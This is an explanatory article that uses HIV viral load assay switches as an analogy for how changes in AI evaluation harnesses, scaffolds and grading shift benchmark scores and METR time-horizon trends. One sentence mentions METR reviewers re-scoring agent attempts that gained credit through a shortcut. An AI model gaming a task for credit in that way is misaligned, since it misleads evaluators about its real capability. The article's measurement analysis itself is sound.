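# Comparing AI models across generations when the test setup changes: lessons from viral load monitoring

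## Viral load tests, AI evaluation harnesses and trend lines

Viral load is the amount of a virus's genetic material in a given volume of blood, and laboratories usually report it in copies per millilitre. Doctors who treat people with HIV measure it every few months to check that the drugs are still suppressing the virus. They use an assay, a laboratory test procedure that includes the reagents, calibration, instrument and rules for reading the result. Two assays can give different numbers for the same blood, so doctors try to use the same assay each time they test a patient.

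People who track progress in AI have a similar problem. They run successive models on a set of tasks, plot the scores against the models' release dates and fit a trend line, which forecasters then extend. A score depends on both the model and the harness, meaning all the software and settings between a model and its score. Evaluators sometimes change their harnesses, and some of the movement in a trend line may come from those changes.

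### A patient and a model

*HIV-1 RNA monitoring with a dual-target diagnostic assay* (Sberna, Gagliardini and colleagues, 2024) describes a man diagnosed with HIV in Rome in March 2010, with a viral load of 23,583 copies per millilitre. Treatment suppressed the virus, and for years his tests found none. In May 2018 the hospital's laboratory replaced its assay, and in June his result was 3,550 copies. His readings then stayed between 912 and 11,220 copies, although his count of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV attacks, remained healthy. His doctors changed his drugs in September 2019, but this did not lower his readings.

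The old assay detected one stretch of the viral genome, the *pol* region. The new one detects *pol* and a second stretch, the LTR, and calculates the viral load from the LTR when it finds no *pol*. In this man it found only the LTR. Earlier laboratory work had shown that particles of this kind carry incomplete genomes and cannot infect new cells, so Sberna and colleagues concluded that such readings are unlikely to mean that treatment has failed. However, they could not sequence the fragments in his blood.

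A frozen sample gives more direct evidence that a change of assay alone can produce such a jump. In *The dual-target approach in viral HIV-1 viremia testing*, Amendola, Sberna and colleagues (2020), working in the same laboratory, retested plasma stored at −80°C since 2015. The old assay had found no virus in it in 2015, but the new assay measured 1,031 copies per millilitre.

The AI case concerns CORE-Bench, a set of tasks in which an AI agent must reproduce the results of published scientific papers from their code and data. The team behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which tests many models on the same benchmarks, ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 with its standard agent software, CORE-Agent, and reported a score of 42%. The older Opus 4.1 had scored 51% with CORE-Agent, so a chart of these results would have shown Anthropic's newer model doing worse than its predecessor. Nicholas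 Carlini, a researcher outside the team, then ran Opus 4.5 with Claude Code, Anthropic's own agent software, and it scored 78%. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (2025) reports that this score rose to 95% after the HAL team corrected some grading errors.

Both of the higher readings were correct, since the RNA fragments were in the man's blood and Opus 4.5 did reproduce the papers. But it would be wrong to interpret the increase from the old number to the new one as a change in the patient or the model.

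### From a blood sample to a number

A viral load test begins with a tube of blood containing EDTA, a chemical that stops clotting. Johns Hopkins Guides' *Viral load assays* recommends EDTA because heparin, another anticoagulant, interferes with later chemical steps in the test. *Cobas Ampliprep/Cobas TaqMan HIV-1 v2.0 Assay* (Taylor, Grabmeier-Pfistershammer and colleagues, 2013) describes two Austrian clinics where the tubes reached the laboratory within two to four hours. Staff spun them for ten minutes to separate the plasma, the liquid part of the blood, from the cells, then froze one millilitre of plasma until the day of the test. Waiting more than six hours to separate the plasma can let the viral RNA break down.

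A machine then extracts the RNA from the plasma. Assays differ in how much plasma they need. Hologic's Aptima, the new assay in Rome, needs 0.7 millilitres. The Abbott RealTime assay it replaced needs 0.8, and Roche's TaqMan v2.0 needs at least 1.0.

There is too little RNA to measure directly, so the assay multiplies it. Most assays use the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), though Aptima uses transcription-mediated amplification. In the PCR assays, an enzyme first copies the RNA into DNA. Primers, short pieces of synthetic DNA, attach to a chosen stretch of the viral genome, and the reaction roughly doubles that stretch in every cycle. Fluorescent probes let the instrument measure the growing quantity at each cycle. The choice of stretch matters because HIV mutates. Taylor and colleagues recount that single mutations at one primer site made an earlier version of the TaqMan assay report too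 little virus, or none, in some patients. Roche's next version targeted two regions.

Calibration turns the glow into a quantity. The instrument records the cycle at which the glow crosses a set threshold. If every cycle doubled the material exactly, a starting amount N would become N × 2^c after c cycles, so a sample with a tenth as much virus would cross the threshold about 3.3 cycles later, since 2^3.3 is about 10. To convert the cycle number into a viral load, the laboratory also needs calibrators, samples that contain known amounts, to establish how many copies each cycle number corresponds to. The manufacturer's conversion factor then gives the result in copies per millilitre. Amendola and colleagues note that each of the three assays they compared has its own conversion factor.

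Finally, the assay has rules for what to report. The limit of quantification is the lowest amount it can report as a reliable number: 20 copies per millilitre for TaqMan v2.0, 30 for Aptima and 40 for RealTime. Just below that limit, an assay can detect the virus but not count it. *Use and Interpretation of Quantitative HIV-1 RNA Test Results*, guidance from the US Association of Public Health Laboratories (APHL), warns that laboratories sometimes misreport such results and clinicians sometimes misread them. Results this low are also hard to repeat. When Amendola and colleagues retested 100 samples in which Aptima had found only the LTR, the same-day repeat confirmed 38% of the results below 30 copies, 80% of those between 100 and 200, and virtually all of those above 200.

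Two assays can therefore disagree for many reasons. *Human Immunodeficiency Virus* (2025), a document from the North Carolina health insurer Blue Cross NC, lists differences in technology, plasma volume, gene target and ability to detect different HIV subtypes.

Clinicians read the results on a logarithmic scale, partly because the range is wide (20 to 10 million copies for TaqMan v2.0) and partly because errors in amplification multiply the result instead of adding a fixed number of copies. A rise of 1 log10 is a tenfold rise, whether from 100 to 1,000 copies or from 100,000 to 1,000,000. Johns Hopkins Guides treats a threefold change, about 0.5 log10, as significant, and advises using the same laboratory and assay for serial tests. The man in Rome went from below 40 copies to 3,550, an apparent rise of at least 1.9 log10.

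### From a model to a score

A language model takes in text and produces text. The harness supplies everything else a test requires. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) uses the word more narrowly, for the structure around the model that lets it carry out a task, such as prompts, tools, control logic, memory and retries, and defines the environment and scoring separately. The broader meaning is more useful for comparisons over time, because altering any of these parts, including the environment and scoring, can change the score while the model stays the same.

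A CORE-Bench task shows how the parts fit together. According to the leaderboard page *CORE-Bench Hard*, the agent in the hardest version receives only a paper's code. It has to install the software the code depends on, run the code, and answer questions about the output and figures.

The harness first sends the model a prompt with the task and instructions. The model returns a command, for example to install a library. The harness runs that command in the environment, a computer system set up for the task, and sends the output back to the model, which returns another command. After many steps, the record of this loop may be longer than the model can take in at once, so some harnesses condense the earlier steps, which is called compaction. OpenAI reports that its GPT-5.5 model performs better on long cybersecurity tasks with compaction than without it.

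Each run has a limited budget of time and tokens, which are the fragments of words that models read and write. A model can fail a task that it would have completed with more time or tokens. When the run ends, the harness extracts the answer from the model's output and passes it to a grader, which is usually another program.

Grading errors can go unnoticed until models improve. CORE-Bench ran each paper's code three times and accepted any answer within a 95% prediction interval around the results. For some papers the three runs gave identical numbers, so the interval had zero width and the grader rejected answers that differed only by tiny rounding errors. These cases were much less apparent when the benchmark was new and the best agents scored around 20%.

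When interpreting a change in a score, it helps to separate the task set from the harness, and the scaffold from the rest of the harness. The task set is the collection of questions or jobs, and the harness runs them. The scaffold is the part of the harness that runs the model as an agent, giving it tools and managing its steps. The rest of the harness includes the budget, the environment and the grader. In the CORE-Bench case, the rise from 42% to 78% came with a new scaffold and the same grading. The rise from 78% to 95% came almost entirely from the grading, because the HAL team accepted answers on eight tasks that the grading program had marked wrong. The team also made a small change to the task set by removing a task that depended on a dataset no longer online.

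Evaluators often change several of these things at once. In its *Time Horizon 1.1* update (2026), METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, enlarged its task set and moved to new evaluation software. To separate the two effects, it ran five models on the old tasks with both the old and the new software.

### Time horizon and doubling time

A percentage score stops being informative as it nears 100%, and percentages on different benchmarks are hard to compare. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed a measure that avoids part of this problem. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that the model is predicted to have a 50% chance of completing.

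To compute it, METR first needs a length for every task. It pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, or uses an estimate where it has no reliable human times. The original 170 tasks ranged from one second to 30 hours. Picking out the right file from a short list, for example, takes a person three seconds. The later suite has about 230 tasks in about 80 families, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). Each model attempts each task several times, and every attempt counts as a pass or a fail. METR then fits a logistic curve, which has the shape of a flattened S, to the results:

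probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, and the fit gives h and β for each model. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and the probability is one half, so h is the time horizon. The parameter β sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer.

If a model has a 60-minute horizon and a β of 1, using base-2 logarithms, the curve predicts success on 73% of attempts at 30-minute tasks, 50% at one-hour tasks, 27% at two-hour tasks and 12% at four-hour tasks. These task lengths don't measure how long the model works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

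A trend's doubling time is how long the measured quantity takes to double. Suppose a model with a horizon of 240 minutes comes out 14 months after the 60-minute one. The horizon has doubled twice, so the doubling time is seven months. With more than two models, METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date and calculates the doubling time from the slope. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days for models released between 2019 and early 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. In its January 2026 update, METR estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023.

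The harness affects this calculation because it affects which tasks a model passes. If the later model in the example had a harness that suited it better, its measured horizon would be longer and the doubling time shorter, even though neither model had changed. Before the main runs, METR tries each new model on a small set of development tasks to choose a suitable scaffold, so not every model uses the same harness. After those runs, reviewers look for attempts that gained credit through a shortcut and re-score them. Epoch AI, a research group that collects benchmark data, reports on its *METR Time Horizons* page that most models ran with the same METR scaffold, but that METR modified it slightly for OpenAI's o1 and o1-preview.

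### How the two fields correspond

In this analogy, the patient corresponds to the line of frontier models, the most capable models available at each date. A specimen, one tube of blood from one day, corresponds to a single model. The assay corresponds to the task set and harness together, since both affect the score.

Both fields also use logarithmic scales. Clinicians count in powers of ten and forecasters in doublings, and 0.5 log10 is about 1.7 doublings. A task set, like an assay, is reliable only within a certain range. In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. The correspondence between viral load tests and AI evaluations is an assumption, to be tested against evidence from both fields.

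## Why a patient's viral load is followed with one assay

The clinical rule is to test a patient's blood at the same laboratory with the same assay each time. If the assay has to change, the doctor needs to re-baseline the patient by measuring the viral load again with the new assay, so that later results have a starting point on the same scale.

### The rule in current guidelines

The US guideline for treating children with HIV still advises clinicians to "consistently use a single HIV RNA assay method" for each patient "when possible", because assays use different methods and differ in sensitivity (*Clinical and Laboratory Monitoring of Pediatric HIV Infection*). Sometimes a laboratory has to switch, as a British one did in April 2013 because its Siemens assay was no longer available in the UK (Tipple, Oomeer and colleagues, 2014, *Service impact of a change in HIV-1 viral load quantification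 assay*).

The US guideline for adults once had a similar rule. The April 2001 version, which appears in HRSA's *Use of Testing for Plasma HIV RNA Levels* (2001), told doctors to confirm a result in the same laboratory with the same technique. *Plasma Viral Load Testing in the Management of HIV Infection*, a 2001 article for family doctors, gave much the same advice for the two tests it recommended before any treatment decision. But the rule is missing from the viral load sections of AIDSinfo's *Guidelines for the Use of Antiretroviral Agents in HIV-1-Infected Adults and Adolescents* (2013) and the current adult guideline, *Laboratory Testing*.

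One possible reason is that the adult guideline now relies on a fixed threshold. It defines virologic failure as a viral load that treatment cannot bring or keep below 200 copies per millilitre. That threshold excludes most cases in which a brief blip or assay variability makes a suppressed virus look active. Small differences between assays matter less if a doctor mainly needs to know whether a patient's viral load is above or below 200 copies.

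Other guidance varies in strength. The insurer Blue Cross NC firmly recommends that laboratories monitor each patient on the same technology platform. APHL estimates that assays usually differ by less than 0.5 log10 and asks laboratories and clinicians to consider this when monitoring a patient's response to treatment. New York State's guideline, *Virologic and Immunologic Monitoring in HIV Care* by Peddireddy, Ojeda-Martinez and Kerr (2025), notes that each manufacturer's assay has its own lower limit of quantification, but does not tell clinicians to keep to one assay.

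Re-baselining has less official support, as the viral load sections of the US guidelines for adults and children do not mention it. But it follows from the same reasoning, since a doctor who cannot compare a new result with the old ones needs a new starting point.

### Where the 0.5 log10 threshold comes from

Two results from the same patient will differ somewhat even if the same laboratory uses the same assay, because the amount of virus in the blood fluctuates and the assay adds its own error. The current adult guideline equates the 0.5 log10 threshold with two standard deviations.

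The threshold can be derived from the spread of single results. Suppose that repeated results from a stable patient have a standard deviation of s, in log10 units, and that the errors in any two results are independent. The variance of the difference between two results is then s² + s², so its standard deviation is s√2. If the errors follow a normal distribution, 95% of differences that arise by chance lie within 1.96 standard deviations of zero:

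smallest significant change = 1.96 × √2 × s ≈ 2.77s

An s of 0.18 log10 gives a threshold of 0.50 log10. The paediatric guideline's threshold of 0.7 log10 for children under two corresponds to an s of about 0.25 by the same formula. That guideline attributes the thresholds to biological variability.

Direct measurements of assay error are roughly consistent with an s of 0.18. In *Multicenter Evaluation of Two Next-Generation HIV-1 Quantitation Assays*, Wiesmann, Ehret and colleagues (2018) compared the Aptima and RealTime assays with Roche's Cobas 6800 in German laboratories. They diluted plasma from four patients to 50 and 200 copies per millilitre and had nine laboratories test each dilution 15 times. At 50 copies, Aptima and RealTime had standard deviations of at most 0.15 log10 for two of the four viral subtypes. For another subtype, Cobas 6800 had a standard deviation of 0.23. Those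 values would give thresholds of about 0.42 and 0.64, before allowing for fluctuation in the patient's viral load.

Lima, Wang and colleagues (2017) reported a much larger estimate in *Estimation of measurement error in plasma HIV-1 RNA assays*. They fitted statistical models to the results of more than 3,300 patients in British Columbia during their first six months of treatment, and found measurement errors of 0.52 to 0.55 log10 for three Roche assays. An s of 0.52 would raise the threshold to 1.44 log10, a 28-fold change. This is probably too high for a patient whose viral load is stable, because the estimate includes all the variation the models failed to explain, and viral loads fall steeply in those first months at a pace that varies between patients.

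The evidence about low viral loads is stronger. Typical gaps between observed and fitted values were 2.2 to 3.5 times as large below 250 copies as above it, and Lima and colleagues recommend repeating tests in this lower range. A change of 0.5 log10 is therefore weaker evidence at 60 copies than at 60,000.

### How a second assay defeats the threshold

An assay that always reads 0.30 log10 too high will still measure changes correctly, because the error is the same in both results and disappears when the doctor subtracts one from the other. If the two results come from different assays, the errors no longer cancel:

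observed change = true change + offset between the assays + chance error

Wiesmann and colleagues measured such an offset in seven patients on treatment, using stored plasma from five dates for each. Cobas 6800 results were on average 0.30 log10 higher than RealTime results and 0.17 log10 higher than Aptima results. Suppose a patient has 1,000 copies per millilitre on RealTime, and the virus then increases by 0.20 log10, to about 1,600 copies. A second RealTime test would show a change well within the range of chance. If the laboratory has since switched to Cobas 6800, the expected result is about 3,200 copies, a rise of 0.50 log10, which reaches the threshold. Switching from Cobas 6800 to RealTime would make a true rise of 0.50 log10 look like 0.20.

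The offset also makes false alarms more common. If s is 0.18 for both assays and the patient's true viral load has not changed, chance produces an apparent rise of at least 0.5 log10 in about 2.5% of comparisons within one assay. After a switch with an offset of 0.30 log10, an apparent rise of that size occurs in about 22% of comparisons.

Repeating the test on the new assay and averaging the results reduces chance error but leaves the whole offset between the assays. Likewise, running an AI model many times under a new harness shrinks the error bar on its score but does not remove the effect of the harness.

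The offset isn't constant, so subtracting 0.30 from every Cobas 6800 result could work fairly well on average for a group of patients and still be wrong for any one of them. In the seven patients, the offset was more noticeable at low viral loads, and the one patient with subtype A did not follow the pattern. In the diluted samples, Cobas 6800 results were about 0.4 log10 above the target values, which the team had set using RealTime. In fresh samples from a Berlin clinic's patients, the average difference between Cobas 6800 and RealTime was only 0.10.

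### Why assays disagree

The three assays differ in ways that affect their results. Wiesmann and colleagues ran all three on 1,011 fresh samples, and the last two columns give the results.

| Assay | Part of the genome detected | Plasma tested | Limit of quantification | Samples given a number | Samples with no virus detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealTime | *pol* | 0.6 ml | 40 copies/ml | 136 | 712 |
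| Aptima | *pol* and LTR | 0.5 ml | 30 copies/ml | 140 | 512 |
| Cobas 6800 | *gag* and LTR | 0.5 ml | 20 copies/ml | 234 | 506 |

The region of the genome that an assay detects matters because some of the viral RNA in a patient's blood may lack it, as probably happened with the man in Rome. Even when the region is present, its sequence may not match the assay's primers. HIV-1 has several genetically different subtypes, and manufacturers designed the early assays around subtype B, the most common one in North America. In *Guidelines for Laboratory Test Result Reporting of Human Immunodeficiency Virus Type 1*, a report from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), Schalla and Schulte (2001) warned that version 1.0 of Roche's Amplicor Monitor missed or underestimated other subtypes, including A, E, F and G. The test was then the most popular viral load test in the United States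 and the only one with federal approval. Roche changed the primers and probes in version 1.5 to measure those subtypes better. A patient with subtype A who moved from version 1.0 to 1.5 could therefore show a higher viral load even if the amount of virus in their blood had not changed.

This case also shows a limit of the same-assay rule. Keeping that patient on version 1.0 would have made successive results easier to compare, but all of them might have been too low. That mattered because doctors at the time used the absolute viral load to decide when to start treatment. According to the paediatric guideline, manufacturers have since designed their assays to measure essentially all subtypes. The assays still cannot accurately measure some rare variants, and Peddireddy and colleagues advise doctors to rely on CD4 counts for patients whose group O virus is one of them.

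Calibration does not necessarily correct a mismatch. In one Roche assay, described in a laboratory manual from the ACTG, a US network that runs trials of HIV treatments, the laboratory adds a known number of copies of a harmless RNA to every specimen. This RNA has the same primer binding sites as HIV but a different probe binding site, so the instrument can measure the two separately and compare them. If a mutation in the patient's virus weakens the binding of the primers, the reaction copies the virus less efficiently than the added RNA, and the calculated viral load is too low.

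Schalla and Schulte hoped that a shared standard would eventually make results from different assays comparable, and advised doctors to choose one assay until then. They noted that 26 laboratories in ten countries had just established the first international standard for HIV-1 RNA. The offsets that Wiesmann and colleagues found 17 years later suggest that this standard did not make assays interchangeable.

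Plasma volume has its largest effect when there is little virus. At 40 copies per millilitre, a 0.5 millilitre sample contains about 20 copies and a 0.2 millilitre sample about 8. With so few copies, the number in the tube varies a good deal by chance. APHL gives the limit of quantification for the Cobas 6800 as 20 copies per millilitre when the laboratory tests 0.5 millilitres, and 50 copies per millilitre when it tests 0.2.

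The tube used to collect blood can raise a viral load result. The British HIV Association's guidelines on monitoring adults with HIV (BHIVA, 2016) cite a study by Griffith and Mayo that found increased HIV RNA in samples from plasma preparation tubes when the viral load was close to the detection limit. These tubes contain a gel that separates plasma from cells. BHIVA still recommends any commercially available assay as suitable for measuring viral load before treatment starts.

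Different limits of quantification can make a stable patient appear to change. If a patient has 30 copies per millilitre, RealTime can report only that the result is below 40, while Cobas 6800 can give a number. This helps explain why Cobas 6800 gave a number for 234 of the Berlin samples and RealTime for only 136. When Wiesmann and colleagues counted only results above 50 copies, the totals were much closer, at 136 and 124. Even so, the three assays often identified different patients as having low but measurable virus. Each assay measured between 58 and 72 samples at 50 to 250 copies, but only 26 samples fell in that range on all three.

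### Why the laboratory and instrument matter too

Two laboratories can get different results with the same assay. In the late 1990s the CDC sent identical frozen plasma samples to about 200 laboratories. Schalla and Schulte report that, among laboratories using Roche's Amplicor Monitor, the highest and lowest results for the same sample differed by 0.8 to 2.2 log10, or roughly 6-fold to 160-fold. For the Bayer and Organon Teknika assays, the difference was at most 0.6 log10. But about 70% of the laboratories used the Roche kit, and a larger group is more likely to include an extreme result. The median results were reproducible, so most laboratories probably agreed much more closely than the highest and lowest results did.

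Wiesmann and colleagues controlled conditions more tightly and still found differences between laboratories. A single laboratory prepared the diluted samples, and every laboratory running a given assay used the same reagent lots, software version and sample volume. Results did not differ significantly among the three Aptima laboratories, but they did among the RealTime laboratories for three of the four subtypes at 200 copies, and among the Cobas 6800 laboratories for two subtypes at both 200 and 50 copies. In one set of samples diluted to 50 copies, one Cobas 6800 laboratory measured about half above 200 copies, the threshold for virologic failure, while another measured all of them below it.

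The 0.30 offset in the seven patients may include a difference between laboratories as well as between assays, because a laboratory in Aachen ran the RealTime and Aptima tests and one in Cologne ran Cobas 6800. The combined difference is the relevant one for a patient whose blood goes to a new laboratory with a new assay, but it would be wrong to attribute all of it to the assay.

A brand name is not enough to identify an assay. Roche's TaqMan v2.0 and Cobas 6800 tests both detect *gag* and the LTR, but they run on different instruments and need different amounts of plasma. Laboratories could also run the Amplicor Monitor version 1.0 kit with either a standard procedure, which measured from 400 to 750,000 copies per millilitre, or an ultrasensitive one, which measured from 50 to 75,000. A patient with a steady 200 copies per millilitre would be reported as "below 400" by the standard procedure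 and as about 200 by the ultrasensitive one.

Doctors often could not tell which assay kit a laboratory had used. Schalla and Schulte describe a telephone survey in which 15 of the 112 laboratories that measured HIV RNA used more than one kit, so sending blood to the same laboratory did not guarantee that it would be tested with the same kit. Of 37 laboratories that supplied sample reports, only nine named the kit. In response, the CDC's working group recommended that every report include the kit's name, manufacturer and version.

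## What happens when a laboratory changes its assay

A laboratory may replace its assay for reasons unrelated to its patients' health, such as a manufacturer withdrawing the old one. This creates a natural experiment, because the assay changes while the patients' treatment stays the same.

### Switches in London, Vienna and Chicago

The London clinic that lost its Siemens assay in April 2013 moved to a Roche assay that could measure down to 20 copies per millilitre instead of 50. Tipple and colleagues followed 190 patients who had been stable on treatment with undetectable virus and then had at least one low but measurable result on the new assay. Clinicians requested 471 viral load tests for these patients, including 274 extra tests caused by the switch. They also requested six drug resistance tests and discussed 16 cases at specialist meetings.

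Some of this work would have been necessary even if the two assays had agreed perfectly. In 109 of the patients, the first result on the new assay was between 20 and 49 copies, which the old assay could only report as undetectable. Those patients accounted for 124 of the 274 extra tests. Because the study included only patients with a measurable result after the switch, it shows how much work each affected patient created, but not how common such patients were. As a rough indication, about 18% of patients with undetectable virus on the old assay had low-level virus on the new one in the laboratory's earlier work.

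A Viennese clinic's switch from Roche's Amplicor assay to Roche's TaqMan v2.0 in August 2009 offers a better comparison, because a clinic in Salzburg kept the same assay throughout. Taylor and colleagues selected 373 Viennese patients whose drugs had not changed and whose results in the year before the switch were all below 50 copies. In the following year, 85 of them (23%) had a result above 50, including 22 with a result above 500. In Salzburg, which used Abbott's RealTime assay, only 1 of 52 similar patients had a detectable result.

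The 85 patients are those whose results rose between one visit and a later one. The old and new assays tested different blood samples, so some of the rises may have been real, and two of the three resistance tests that followed found new mutations. But most of the rises did not last. Of the 75 patients with a result above 50 who had another test at their next visit, 49 were then below 50 on the same new assay. The clinic's 132 repeat tests and three resistance tests cost about €11,000.

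Taylor and colleagues also ran TaqMan v2.0 and RealTime on the same 77 samples from Salzburg patients with long-term suppression. Twelve samples had more than 50 copies on TaqMan and no detectable virus on RealTime, while one had 76 copies on RealTime and none on TaqMan. This is evidence that TaqMan gave higher readings, although the comparison did not include Amplicor, the assay that Vienna had replaced.

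A change of assay made patients at a large public HIV clinic in Chicago appear healthier. In February 2005, the laboratory serving the clinic replaced Amplicor with Versant, a branched-DNA assay that amplifies the signal from the viral RNA instead of copying the RNA itself. The clinic's quality monitoring then recorded an increase in the proportion of patients with suppressed virus. *Reliability at the Lower Limits of HIV-1 RNA Quantification in Clinical Samples* (Lubelchek, Max and colleagues, 2009) tested whether the new assay was responsible. The study included 419 patients with stable CD4 counts and no significant change in treatment, and excluded anyone with a result of 1,000 copies or more. Before the switch, 39% of these patients had results above 75 copies, compared with 5% afterwards.

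The assays' different limits of quantification cannot explain the drop, because Lubelchek and colleagues counted Amplicor results between 50 and 75 as undetectable. The clinic collected blood in plasma preparation tubes throughout, which probably contributed, because these tubes tend to raise PCR results more than branched-DNA results. Anyone who judged the clinic by its suppression rate could have credited its doctors with an improvement caused by the change of assay.

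### A change of assay between drug trials

Switching assays can also change how well a drug appears to work. ViiV Healthcare, a drug company, used RealTime in its main trials of a two-drug HIV treatment, dolutegravir and lamivudine, then used Roche's Cobas 6800 in two newer trials of the same drugs. Low-level virus appeared more often in the newer trials, and doctors at some sites reported that their local laboratories found the virus suppressed when the central laboratory did not. In *Impact of HIV-1 RNA Assay Selection on Low-Level Viremia*, Geretti, Wang and colleagues (2026) used RealTime to retest stored plasma from the two newer trials, taken from the same blood draws as the Cobas samples.

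One of the trials enrolled people whose virus was already suppressed, and assessed the treatment's success at week 48. The team retested all 189 samples from that week on RealTime. Cobas 6800 had measured 50 copies or more in 20 of them (11%), and RealTime did in 5 (3%). Seventeen samples reached 50 copies only on Cobas 6800 and 2 only on RealTime, whereas chance alone would have produced roughly equal numbers.

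Geretti and colleagues emphasise that, across all the retested samples from this trial, 91 of the 99 with at least 50 copies on Cobas 6800 had fewer than 50 on RealTime. In the other trial, whose participants were starting treatment, the figure was 159 of 233. These proportions probably overstate the disagreement between the assays. The team chose many of the samples for their high Cobas 6800 results, and results selected in this way tend to be lower on a second test even with the same assay. The week 48 comparison avoids this problem because it included every sample.

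ViiV funded the analysis, and all but one of the authors worked for ViiV or GSK. The lower readings also make ViiV's drugs look more effective. But the pattern agrees with the 0.30 log10 offset that Wiesmann and colleagues measured independently.

### Limits of agreement

To judge whether two assays are interchangeable for a particular patient, a doctor needs to know how much the difference between them varies from sample to sample, as well as the average difference. Statisticians usually describe this variation with limits of agreement, the range expected to contain about 95% of the differences between two methods applied to the same samples.

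To calculate them, a laboratory tests each sample with both assays and subtracts one result from the other, in log10 units. It then finds the mean and standard deviation of these differences:

limits of agreement = mean difference ± 2 × standard deviation of the differences

The multiplier is often given more exactly as 1.96. The calculation works best when the differences roughly follow a normal distribution and do not depend on the viral load.

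Sivapalasingam, Wangechi and colleagues (2009), in *Monitoring Virologic Responses to Antiretroviral Therapy in HIV-Infected Adults in Kenya*, applied this method to 100 patients starting treatment in Mombasa. They wanted to know whether Cavidi's low-cost assay, which measures the activity of an HIV enzyme, could replace two more expensive ones, Roche's Amplicor and Bayer's Versant, which the Chicago laboratory also used. The last column below converts the wider limit into an ordinary ratio.

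| Assays compared | Mean difference (log10) | Limits of agreement (log10) | Ratio at the wider limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cavidi and Amplicor | 0.09 | −1.13 to 1.32 | about 21-fold |
| Cavidi and Versant | 0.45 | −0.61 to 1.51 | about 32-fold |
| Amplicor and Versant | 0.26 | −1.44 to 1.96 | about 91-fold |

All three mean differences are below 0.5 log10, the usual threshold for a significant change, but all the limits extend well beyond it. Cavidi and Amplicor agreed closely on average, yet their results for a single sample could differ 21-fold. Sivapalasingam and colleagues therefore concluded that laboratories should not switch between the assays when monitoring an individual patient.

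Subtracting the mean difference between Amplicor and Versant would centre the limits on zero, at −1.70 and 1.70, but leave the range just as wide. Testing more patients would not narrow it much either, because more data would make the estimate of the mean difference more precise but would not reduce how much the difference varies from sample to sample.

Some of the spread would exist even without a change of assay. The difference between two results from one assay with a standard deviation of 0.18 log10 has limits of about −0.5 and 0.5. Differences between laboratories may also have widened the Kenyan limits, since each of the three assays ran in a different laboratory and none of them had an external quality assurance programme.

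Other pairs of assays agree much better. Sollis, Smit and colleagues reviewed 37 studies in *Systematic Review of the Performance of HIV Viral Load Technologies* (2014) and reported limits of agreement of −0.47 to 0.15 log10 for RealTime and a later Versant assay that uses PCR. A doctor could switch a patient between these two assays with little risk of a false change of 0.5 log10. But 10% to 30% of paired results from TaqMan v2.0 and RealTime differed by more than 0.5 log10.

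Sollis and colleagues criticise the studies they reviewed for relying on correlation, which does not measure whether two assays give the same result. If one assay always gave ten times the result of another, their results would be perfectly correlated on a log scale, but a patient who moved between them would appear to have a tenfold change in viral load.

Limits of agreement are less reliable when many results are too low to measure. Geretti and colleagues assigned a value of 19 copies to every Cobas 6800 result below its limit of quantification, and 39 to every such RealTime result. Two unmeasurable results for the same sample therefore counted as a difference of −0.31 log10. Cobas 6800 gave higher readings among the measurable results, but the mean difference at week 48 was −0.32, which would suggest that it gave lower ones. The team warned that the substituted values had strongly influenced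 the calculation.

### When a switch does little harm

Assays whose results differ by large factors can still support the same decision. Sollis and colleagues found that all the assays then in use were sensitive enough to detect 1,000 copies per millilitre, the level at which the World Health Organization had advised doctors since 2013 to suspect treatment failure. A doctor who only needs to know whether a patient has 300 copies or 30,000 can use any of them.

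In the Kenyan study, all 97 patients who had at least 400 copies on Amplicor before treatment also had detectable virus on the Cavidi assay. Their median viral load was about 204,500 copies, so even a 20-fold underestimate would have left a typical patient far above 400. After at least 24 weeks of treatment, the Cavidi assay detected no virus in 62 of the 65 patients who were below 400 on Amplicor.

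The choice of assay still matters with a threshold of 1,000 copies, since a patient with 800 copies on one assay could easily have 1,200 on another. But a switch can reclassify only patients whose results are close to the threshold. If the new assay reads 0.30 log10 higher, it doubles each result, so patients who had 500 to 999 copies on the old assay would move above the threshold. Most patients on successful treatment have far fewer than 500 copies.

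How often the two assays classify a sample differently depends on the threshold. Of the 189 week 48 samples that Geretti and colleagues retested, 19 were classified differently at 50 copies, but only two at 200. The few patients with results near 200 copies can still be classified differently at the higher threshold. In the two trials together, 58 of the 71 samples with at least 200 copies on Cobas 6800 had fewer than 200 on RealTime, although the selection of high results probably inflated this figure as well.

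Sollis and colleagues still recommend monitoring each patient on one platform unless studies have found no clinically relevant difference between the assays. Their two conclusions are compatible because an offset between assays distorts a measured change at any viral load, but affects a comparison with a fixed threshold only when the result is close to the threshold.

### Parallel testing and re-baselining

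A laboratory that has to change its assay can run the old and new assays on the same samples for a time, which is called parallel testing. This measures the difference between the assays directly, because each sample contains the same amount of virus whichever assay is used. METR did something similar when it ran five models with both its old and new evaluation software.

Parallel testing can also provide a formula for converting results. *Performance Evaluation of the Fully Automated NeuMoDx RT-PCR Platform* reports repeated tests of known concentrations on NeuMoDx, a new testing platform for two herpesviruses, and on the laboratory's two routine assays. Repeated results varied by 6% to 26% on one of the routine assays and by 1% to 4% on the new platform. A formula can correct for a consistent difference between assays, but it cannot remove this random variation from the old results.

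Geretti and colleagues recommend parallel testing when a trial changes platforms, but consider it unrealistic in many large multinational trials and in places with few resources. Their study shows that stored samples are a partial substitute if someone froze enough plasma before the switch and the old assay is still available. They warn that misclassified results may be impossible to reconcile once a trial is under way.

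Re-baselining requires only the new assay, but it gives the doctor no way to compare the patient's new results with the old ones. If a patient's last result on the old assay was 1,000 copies/mL and the first on the new assay is 2,000 copies/mL, the doctor cannot tell whether the virus increased or the assays measure differently. Testing the same blood sample on both assays would show which.

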